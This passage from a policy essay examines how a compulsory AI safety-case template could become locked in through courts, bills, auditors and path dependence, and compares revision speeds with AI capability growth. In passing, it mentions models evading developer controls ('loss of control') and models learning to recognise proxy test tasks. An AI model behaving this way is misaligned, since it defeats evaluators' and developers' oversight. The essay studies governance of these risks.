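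That shortage is a reason to expect a template. An agency that can't read five long arguments from scratch will want them in the same format, with the answers in the same places. Standardising only the cover sheet would save little time, because the reasoning is what takes so long to read.

### Courts and reasonable care

Under negligence law, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a person or company that failed to take reasonable care. A court decides after the harm what care an AI developer should have taken, rather than applying a rule written in advance. It may look at voluntary standards and common practice to judge what a careful company would have done. A published safety-case template could therefore matter in court even if no government had adopted it.

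The best-known American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the forecasts that might have sent them into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found against the tugs' owner, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

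By the same reasoning, an AI developer that completed the standard template would have helpful evidence of care but could still lose. If every company used harmless proxy tasks that models had learned to recognise, a court could find them all careless. Courts are therefore less prone to ossification than the other routes, because a judge can refuse to rely on the template before anyone revises it.

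The pressure on a developer favours the template more than the law does. A company that departed from the template for good reasons would have to explain those reasons to a jury after something had gone badly wrong. Its lawyers will probably advise it to complete the template as well, whether or not its engineers learn anything from doing so.

Legislators could remove the courts' freedom by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. An outdated template would then protect the companies that used it. OpenAI's blueprint proposes liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to write a workable legal standard.

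Congress may create a new duty for courts to interpret. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Because the duty would set only a goal, judges would need a way to tell whether a company had complied, and a recognised template would be one of the first things lawyers on both sides would use.

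### One company document for two laws

A company that operates in both California and Europe would rather write one document than two. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the EU Code requires.

OpenAI's definition of "systemic risk" visibly combines California's catastrophic risks with the EU's systemic risks. It includes California's figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its four categories come from the EU Code: cyber offence, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. California's SB 53 has no counterpart to harmful manipulation. The entry on loss of control draws on both sources. It covers a model that evades its developer's controls and, following California's list of crimes, a model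 whose conduct would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

Some duties still differ by jurisdiction. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model when the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. An American subsidiary is responsible for compliance in California and an Irish one for compliance in Europe.

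OpenAI's published framework does not use the phrase "safety case", but in it OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification might lapse, in wording close to the Code's. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs proxy tests for dangerous abilities, and it chooses in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a higher tier of risk. The framework describes those tiers in words and gives no scores. OpenAI can therefore replace a test without changing the framework, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework what result would stop a release.

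OpenAI reviews its framework for regulators at least once every 12 months, and its legal department oversees the changes. It keeps a separate rulebook of its own, the Preparedness Framework, which includes some practices that go further than the law. Keeping the two separate is sensible because researchers can improve the rulebook without having to satisfy two legal regimes each time. But the framework for regulators will tend to change with the law, while the newest thinking may go into the Preparedness Framework.

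A combined document would also spread a template from one jurisdiction to another. If a European standard prescribed an argument structure, OpenAI could split its framework in two or use the European structure in California as well. Using the European structure for both is less work, and California would then receive European-style arguments it had not asked for.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, three substantial frontier AI bills were circulating in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them and finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no safety-case requirement in any of the bills.

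The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require models to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require a developer to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and stay within them. In the sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework" before wide use, which resembles the duty to persuade that underlies a safety case. Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The announcement does not mention safety cases.

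Whether the SAFE AI Act would adapt depends on the standards officials wrote under it. A limit on capability growth requires a measure of capability and a numerical threshold, so the bill could go as far as setting a pass mark. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The delay would give officials time to write better standards, but they would need to keep rewriting them as new models appeared.

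Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Under licensing, a developer that gets no answer cannot release its model. It therefore has a strong incentive to use whatever format the licensing office prefers, even if the office calls the format a suggestion.

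The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues, and contains no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

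The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the goal that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. It also lists topics for a company's framework, much as SB 53 does. Its definitions, rulemaking powers and framework requirements don't mention the term "safety case". But a framework would have to explain how the company incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices and methods. If a safety-case template became widely accepted, every large developer would have to say what it was doing about the template, even if the statute didn't change.

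The July text also shows that how easily a rule can change depends on who has the power to change it. An Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year, so those could change fairly quickly. The definition of a frontier model, which covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, would be harder to change. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the official could raise that threshold but not lower it. The drafters told the official to take account of more efficient algorithms, but such algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation. If those models began to fall below the threshold, only Congress could lower it.

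In Britain, the House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (November 2026) considers the evidence that developers should provide before release. A committee's recommendations do not bind ministers or companies. The government normally replies within about two months, and any recommendation it accepted would still need a statute, a regulator or a contract to make it binding.

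The table places the main instruments on the scale from goal to pass mark.

| Instrument | Force in December 2026 | How far down the scale it goes | Argument required for a particular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Topics | No safety case; companies publish frameworks and reports |
| EU AI Act | In force | Goal, with testing as one required kind of evidence | No safety case |
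| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Topics | A justification of acceptable risk, in any structure |
| EU harmonised standards for general-purpose models | Planned | Undecided | Undecided |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Binding where a contract cites it | Goal | A safety case, with no single set structure |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending in committee | Topics, with further detail left to an official | No safety case among the framework requirements |
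| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly a pass mark | Depends on standards not yet written |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Depends on what the licensing office accepts | Developer needs approval before release |

The third column does not fully determine the fourth. Defence Standard 00-56 stays near the top of the scale and still requires a full safety case, whereas the SAFE AI Act could impose a numerical limit without requiring any argument.

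### When auditors use a template as their checklist

A template can also become compulsory without any official choosing it. Suppose a law requires only that an independent auditor assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. The auditor needs something to compare the developer's work with. The field is new and a published template is free, so the auditor turns each box in the template's diagram into a question.

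The first developer argues that its model lacks dangerous abilities, answers every question in the template and gets a clean report. A second developer has a stronger model and relies on isolation and monitoring, so it leaves half the template blank, and the auditor records each blank as a deficiency. The developer can correctly object that the law never mentions the template. But its board, its insurer and the regulator have all seen a report with a dozen deficiencies, and the developer will probably fill in the blanks in next year's safety case.

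The researchers who wrote the template may not know that this has happened. Only the auditor can change the checklist, and doing so would make the auditor's assessments harder to defend. If a model causes harm after an assessment, an auditor that followed a published method can cite that method, but one that accepted an unfamiliar argument can cite only its own judgement.

A template could start to become binding soon. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California's legislature passed two bills on AI auditing in 2026. Lehane describes SB 813 as a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 as registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. Deciding who may audit does not settle what auditors should look for, and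 an auditor hired in December will have little time to develop a method before writing a report.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes further into method than either of those descriptions suggests. To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The organisation could then lose its licence for departing from those methods in a way that seriously impaired its work, even though Congress had not chosen them. Approval would be easiest for an applicant whose plan resembled the last successful one. After a few rounds of approvals, several organisations might hold government licences based on much the same checklist.

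The drafters anticipated some of this. An applicant would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier AI, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. An organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Following the checklist would not be a defence, so an auditor would have a strong reason to look beyond it, at least for dangers that might come to light while it still holds the licence.

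Supporters of this model expect competition between verifiers to make it work. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won’t work", but that competition between accountable verifiers will. Competition would help if a developer with an unusual but sound argument could find a verifier willing to read it, though a developer with a bad argument could also shop around for a lenient verifier.

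The market is also very small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Government assessors would be just as tempted to use a checklist. But a legislature could order them to publish it and take complaints about it, whereas a private firm may regard its checklist as a trade secret.

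## Why the first template tends to persist

Once a statute, standard or auditor's checklist has made one safety-case template the norm, a better template may fail to replace it even if everyone involved agrees that it is better. Economists call this path dependence. An early choice persists because each later choice makes it harder to abandon. They have mostly studied the effect in technology markets. Applying it to safety cases is reasoning by analogy, since nobody has yet measured it there.

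### How typists settled the keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous. In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. He spent six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could impress customers by quickly typing "TYPE WRITER" using only that row.

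QWERTY typewriters sold poorly at first, and the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Competitors were soon selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam and a keyboard with the ten most useful letters in the home row. The whole industry was adopting QWERTY by the mid-1890s, even though the mechanical reason for it, preventing typebar jams, was disappearing.

David's explanation is touch typing, which people learned on Remington's keyboard from its start in the late 1880s. A typewriter is of little use without a typist who knows its layout, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy one. The investment in training was hard to reverse because learning a second layout was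 expensive, so manufacturers, who could change their keys cheaply, adapted their machines to the typists.

### Arthur's adoption rule

The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this kind of story into a mathematical model. People arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. What each person gets from a technology is a fixed amount, which depends on that person's tastes, plus an amount that grows with the number of earlier adopters. For someone who prefers A, the two payoffs are:

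- from A: a + r × n<sub>A</sub>
- from B: b + r × n<sub>B</sub>

Here a is larger than b, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is the amount each of them adds to that technology's payoff. The person chooses the technology with the larger payoff, and so chooses B once n<sub>B</sub> − n<sub>A</sub> is greater than (a − b) / r. The rule for someone who prefers B is the same with A and B swapped.

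Suppose people value their preferred technology at 2 more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once one technology is three adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other choose it, so its lead keeps growing. Until then, the lead moves up and down like a series of coin tosses. The first three people have a one in four chance of deciding the outcome for everyone who comes later. Even the first person's choice raises that technology's chance of winning from one in two to two in three.

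The order of arrival is an example of what Arthur calls small events, details too minor for an observer's model to include. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road might determine which side everyone uses from then on.

In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert reproduces a table from Arthur's 1989 article in which one of two technologies is better in the long run. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3. After 30 adoptions each, both would be at 13, and B would be ahead from then on. But the first adopter chooses A, the next has slightly more reason to do the same, and nobody ever tries B. The inability template is somewhat like A, because it is easy to complete but likely to expire early.

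Arthur adds that the most common real case fits none of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. This case is the closest parallel to ossification, and it can occur without bad luck or a poor first choice.

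### What would hold a safety-case template in place

Reviewers' training helps the first template persist. If a regulator trains twenty people to read safety cases in one format, they learn where developers tend to hide a weak assumption and which follow-up questions get useful answers. A case in another format takes them longer, and they miss more. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment. The reviewers' shared way of reading a case is similar because it is expensive to build and much of it is useless for anything else.

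The safety-case software that Lee and colleagues want could also help the first template persist. It would be useful, but a database with a compulsory field for "proxy task" couldn't accommodate an argument that doesn't use one.

Approved cases also become precedents. The tenth developer to use a template can copy from nine cases that passed, and an official who approved those nine would find it awkward to reject the tenth for a flaw they all share. The first developer to use a new format has no approved case to copy, and may also lack legal protection if the law presumes compliance only for those who follow the published template.

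A developer's past spending can also favor the first template, because much of what it paid for is reusable. A developer that has spent two years building proxy tasks, training staff and hiring auditors around one argument can use them again for the next model, while a different argument might need new ones. The template may also influence which problems researchers choose to work on.

Drafting costs are probably the weakest of these forces, since in 2026 a developer could have an AI model rewrite a long safety case in a new format quickly and cheaply. But this is more likely to preserve the first template than to displace it. Developers who can switch formats cheaply will use the one reviewers already know, just as typewriter makers built the keyboard typists already knew, so the reviewers' habits will determine the format.

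### Four developers and a better template

Suppose four developers all use an old template when someone publishes a better one. In this invented example, the new template is worth 5 points more to each developer, perhaps because it leads to fewer disputes about evidence, but the effort of switching offsets 2 points of that gain. Either template is worth another 1.5 points to a developer for each other developer who uses it, because they share tools and experienced reviewers.

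All four developers would like to switch together, but none would like to switch alone. A developer that switches alone gains 5 but loses 2 from switching and 4.5 from no longer sharing a template with the other three, a net loss of 1.5. If all four switch, they still share a template, so each gains 5 and loses only 2, a net gain of 3.

Once one developer has switched, a second who follows loses the benefit of sharing a template with two others but gains the benefit of sharing one with the first, and comes out 1.5 ahead. The third and fourth have even more to gain, so one volunteer would be enough to get all four to switch.

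Now suppose the law treats the old template as the normal way to show compliance. A developer that departs from it faces delays, extra legal work and a greater risk of losing in court. The table shows what each developer gains or loses by switching, for three sizes of legal penalty.

| Who switches | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first developer, alone | −1.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
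| The second, after one has switched | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| The third, after two have switched | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| The fourth, after three have switched | +7.5 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| Each developer, if all switch together | +3 | +1 | −1 |

A penalty of 2 increases the loss from moving first and means the second developer no longer wants to follow, so two developers would have to move at the same time to start the process. Without a penalty, each developer would gain 3 from a joint switch. If the penalty exceeds 3, developers can no longer solve the problem among themselves. With a penalty of 4, for example, even a unanimous agreement to switch would leave every developer worse off, so they would be right to keep the old template even if they trusted one another completely.

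A regulator could coordinate the change. Removing the penalty would help, but the developers would then be back in the first column, where nobody wants to go first. The regulator could also retrain its reviewers and announce a date after which it will expect the new template from everyone. Each developer would then gain 3. With less effort, it could instead give one volunteer a benefit worth slightly more than 1.5, such as a faster review, and wait for the others to follow.

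Waiting makes this harder. If ten developers were using the old template, the first to leave would lose 10.5, even without a legal penalty. Arthur similarly finds that small subsidies have no effect once a technology is locked in, and advises governments that have a clear favourite to support it from the start. But Arthur also warns that a technology's eventual returns can be hard to judge in advance. If the new template turned out to be worth only 1 more than the old one, each developer would have lost 1 because of the regulator's deadline.

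### The case that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that stories like these prove less than they seem to. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but the people who made it could not have known that at the time. In the third, people end up with a worse result even though a better one is feasible, or was at the time. They accept that the first two are common, but regard only the third as a market failure and doubt that it happens much.

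Their main reason is that somebody can gain by fixing a bad outcome. People with foresight can see that a better technology will win and adopt it early. Its owner can cut the price for early customers and recover the money later. Users can also agree to switch together.

This argument works well against the example of the four developers. A developer that thinks one step ahead will see that the others would gain by following it, and that it would end up with +3 after only a temporary loss. There are also so few frontier developers that they could meet to discuss switching, which millions of typists could not do. With no legal penalty, they would probably manage to switch.

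The history of the keyboard is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) report in a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, that a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the US Navy study that had favoured the rival Dvorak keyboard. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

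None of this refutes David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role David gave to independent typing teachers, and that David was mainly arguing that history influences outcomes, with market failure a minor point. Early events may well have determined which keyboard layout became standard without doing much harm.

Puffert also argues that second-degree cases matter. People often lock in a technology before they know how good the alternatives are, and the resulting losses can be large even if nobody chose foolishly. A legislature that adopted the best AI template of 2025 could be in this position by 2027. If everyone then knew of a better template worth the cost of switching, and the old one stayed in force, the case would become third-degree.

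### When lawmakers make the choice

Liebowitz and Margolis limit their conclusion to markets. They write that "less is known" outside markets, and they are "less sanguine" about law that develops out of earlier law, because it is less able to make the jumps that let markets escape lock-in.

Liebowitz and Margolis's remedies look weaker for a compulsory safety-case template. A developer can foresee that a new template would be better and still be penalised for using it. Ownership doesn't help much either. Researchers and government institutes give templates away, so nobody stands to make a fortune from a better one, while a company that sells audit software for the old one could lose sales. Developers can still coordinate, but the most they can do together is ask officials to change the rule. Officials would at least listen to a handful of rich companies with the same complaint. Liebowitz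 and Margolis suggest that politicians, and lawyers with novel arguments, may sometimes do what entrepreneurs do in a market.

The example also includes only a template's value to developers. A template that exposed more dangers might greatly benefit the public but harm a company that wants to release its model next month, in which case developers would be content with the old one. The market remedies all depend on somebody being able to profit from the improvement, but the public, which would benefit most, has no part in the transaction.

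British coal wagons show how rules can protect an outdated choice. The railways still hauled small, antiquated wagons well into the twentieth century. Many belonged to the collieries, and older regulations required the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate their owners. Puffert reports Scott's finding that modern wagons and facilities would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. The small wagons nevertheless survived until the government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. Van Vleck defends them as an efficient way to make small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Scott did not calculate the cost of changing the rules sooner, so the case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test.

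Some evidence suggests that the first template need not persist. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a study by Kobayashi and Ribstein of how American states adopted laws for limited liability companies. The laws tended strongly towards uniformity, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is encouraging for AI law because it suggests that states can copy selectively. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a state has trained its reviewers and approved its first cases.

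The objection seems right about voluntary templates but much less reliable once the law penalises departures, especially when officials can't easily change the text. Even then, as Liebowitz and Margolis insist, the cost of the remedy has to be counted. In the four-developer example, the joint gain is 12. If consulting, redrafting and retraining reviewers would cost more than that, the regulator should keep the old template unless the public also gains from the new one.

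### Signs of early convergence

Feakins and colleagues trace much of the work on AI safety cases to two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. The cyber inability template and a later sketch of a control argument both build directly on Clymer and colleagues' categories. Two widely read international documents, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use both papers to define a safety case. The illustrative case in Buhl and colleagues' paper also uses an inability argument and cites Clymer and colleagues for it.

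The same people also appear repeatedly as co-authors. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen documents, of which eleven are research papers or posts and two are company safety frameworks. Nine of the eleven have at least one of Buhl, Clymer, Hilton, Irving and Korbak as a co-author. The list is illustrative and concentrates on a few organisations, so it probably exaggerates the overlap.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* then cited the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence had already reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases altogether. The idea may still be a good one for AI, but it reached an international report on the basis of a short passage, without much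 discussion of that history.

Shared citation falls far short of lock-in. Researchers can freely stop citing a paper, and people often cite work to disagree with it, as Feakins and colleagues do. Two reports can also share a definition of "safety case" without requiring the same argument. Alternatives remain in use. Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 papers alongside York's BIG argument and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues offer a different structure, which organizes the argument around the controls a developer applies during development, at deployment and afterwards.

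In Arthur's model, lock-in begins when people who prefer one technology start choosing the other because of its lead. The equivalent here would be a developer rewriting its safety case from the form it thinks best into the usual form because reviewers expect it. Feakins and colleagues report no example of this.

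## How long revision takes compared with AI progress

An old safety-case template is dangerous only from when one of its assumptions fails until someone updates the text. The length of that period depends on how fast officials can revise a rule and how fast advances in AI make its assumptions false.

### Where the time goes

Suppose officials learn in January that a test in a compulsory safety-case template no longer tracks the danger.

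If a US federal statute names the test, a member of Congress has to introduce an amending bill, a committee has to take it up, both chambers have to pass the same wording, and the president has to sign it. Congress can do all this in days when its leaders agree, but a bill usually spends most of its time waiting for a committee to take it up. Bills that haven't passed when a two-year Congress ends lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act, for example, will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first. An amendment that passes may also take effect only after a delay, like the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply.

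If an agency rule names the test, the agency can change the test without Congress. *The US Rulemaking Process* (Lubbers, 2010) lists the minimum steps, which date from 1946. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes written public comments, and publishes a final rule with an explanation.

Much of the delay comes before the agency publishes notice of a proposed rule. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) says that courts throw out a proposal that does not adequately foreshadow the final rule or identify the studies behind it. The agency therefore has to largely choose the replacement test before inviting public comment, and new models may appear during the comment period. Lawsuits and petitions can then keep the rule changing for years after the agency issues the final version.

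An international standard takes even longer, usually about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A working group drafts the text, a committee debates it until there is broad agreement, and national standards bodies vote on a draft for 12 weeks and often on a final version for another eight. The two votes take only about five months in total. Most of the remaining time is spent getting experts from many countries to agree, and nearly all of them have other jobs.

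ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, but only to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee that waits for the five-year review to deal with a broken test might publish the replacement in year eight.

### Has American rulemaking ossified?

Administrative lawyers have argued about ossification since the early 1990s, but they use the word slightly differently, to mean that rulemaking has become too slow for agencies to do properly. That slowness is one reason a safety-case template might stay in use after its assumptions stop being true.

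McGarity (1992) wrote the classic statement of the complaint, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. Rulemaking was supposed to be simple, but Congress, presidents and courts had added procedures, analyses and reviews. Under the "hard look" doctrine, for instance, judges expect an agency to explain its decision in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from what it did before. McGarity concluded that agencies were regulating less, taking longer, abandoning proposals and looking for ways around the process.

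The last of these matters most for safety cases. An agency that finds rulemaking too slow could put its template into guidance instead, where it could revise the template quickly. But the agency could also adopt a bad template this way without asking the public.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked McGarity's claims against 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. It compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

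| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

The department issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period and abandoned hardly any more of its proposals. It became slower, but it still finished about 90 per cent of its rules within two years. That is acceptable by McGarity's measure, which treated one to two years as normal for an agency in the 1960s and five years as troubling. An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little sign of ossification. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 2008 study by O'Connell, in which nine of ten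 agencies averaged less than two years.

Pierce objects that the thesis was only about the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, although he admits that its supporters, himself included, often describe it too broadly. He also argues that Yackee and Yackee began timing the rules too late. In a study he cites of ninety Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it, so he infers that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years.

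That inference is shaky because it assumes that Interior's staff split their time as the EPA's did. It also allows two years to finish a rule after proposing it, when most Interior rules needed less than one. With one year, the same calculation gives under four years. But Pierce's point about high stakes is good, and Yackee and Yackee's own data offer some support for it. In the later period, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules, which tend to involve disputed science and angry landowners.

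High stakes don't always mean delay, though. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts 61 major rules that the Obama administration completed by the end of 2012 under two 2010 laws, one on finance and one on health care. Officials can evidently work quickly when the president wants them to. But the count leaves out unfinished rules, and both laws were presidential priorities. The third edition of an AI testing rule probably wouldn't be one unless something had just gone wrong.

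Nobody has systematically timed a large sample of high-stakes rules from start to finish, as Pierce concedes. I think an uncontested update to a safety-case template could take a year or two, and a contested one several years. Updates that affect whether a company may release its most valuable product are likely to be contested.

### How often the texts have changed

The table compares official standards with the frameworks that two AI companies wrote for themselves.

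| Text | Dates | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards in general | Review at least every five years | Five years or more if the committee waits for the review |
| DO-178B and DO-178C, standards for aircraft software | December 1992; December 2011 | 19 years |
| GSN community standard | 2011; 2018; 2021 | About six years, then three |
| EU AI Act standards for high-risk systems | Requested May 2023, due April 2025 | Committees missed the deadline for the first versions |
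| EU AI Act standards for general-purpose models | Still at the planning stage in December 2026 | No first version yet |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Mostly December 2023; rewrite announced August 2026 | 32 months for most of the text |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, versions 3.2 to 3.4 | 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Four weeks, then six |

A long gap between versions does not show that a standard was failing. DO-178B could have stayed sound for much of its 19 years, since aircraft software changed more slowly than AI models do. The GSN dates are more telling in one respect, because new versions took three to six years even though a volunteer group maintains the standard and no law requires anyone to use it.

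Companies can also be slow to revise their safety frameworks. OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by 7 August the company was monitoring all use of Astra with software tools, 11 days before it announced the framework's rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old framework, which the company had just called out of date, to place the model at the Critical level for cyber capability.

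Anthropic (2023) introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company issued three versions of it in ten weeks in the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

Revising this quickly lets a company fix a bad threshold within a month, but it also lets the company weaken a good one. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50 on some test, and the next model scores 52 a few weeks before its launch. The company could add the safeguards, or it could raise the threshold to 60. The higher threshold might be correct, but the company would be choosing it while it had a strong incentive to avoid delaying the launch.

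A new threshold can be stricter or looser than the old one, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether a policy is getting stricter. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so outsiders can see exactly what has changed, but they cannot stop the change. The slow steps of agency rulemaking at least give people a chance to object before a rule takes effect.

### Doublings per review cycle

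METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

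At that rate, five doublings fit in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply, nearly 17 in a five-year review cycle, and less than half of one in the six weeks between Anthropic's last two versions.

These numbers compare two speeds and are not a forecast. The best public models in November had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Five doublings would raise that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, which is at least imaginable. Nearly 17 doublings would raise it to about 1,400 years of full-time work. No one has a task that long to test a model on, and the trend may not last that long.

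The estimate also changes. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, there would be 14 doublings in five years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although one kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

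Some doublings of AI time horizons are also harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

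The tasks are also unusually tidy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the horizon on real work would trail the extrapolation by only about 18 months at METR's rate, giving rule-makers little extra time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has also been growing more slowly than the extrapolations. Judgement is another weakness of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

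For a safety case, the number of doublings matters less than whether any of them breaks an assumption. A proxy task might stop being valid after one doubling, but a veto for the chief scientist could still be useful after all 17.

### How much of the time a template would be wrong

A simple model illustrates the effect of slow revision. Let L be the average number of months until the first of a template's assumptions fails, and T the number of months between revisions. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate, and each revision fixes every failed assumption.

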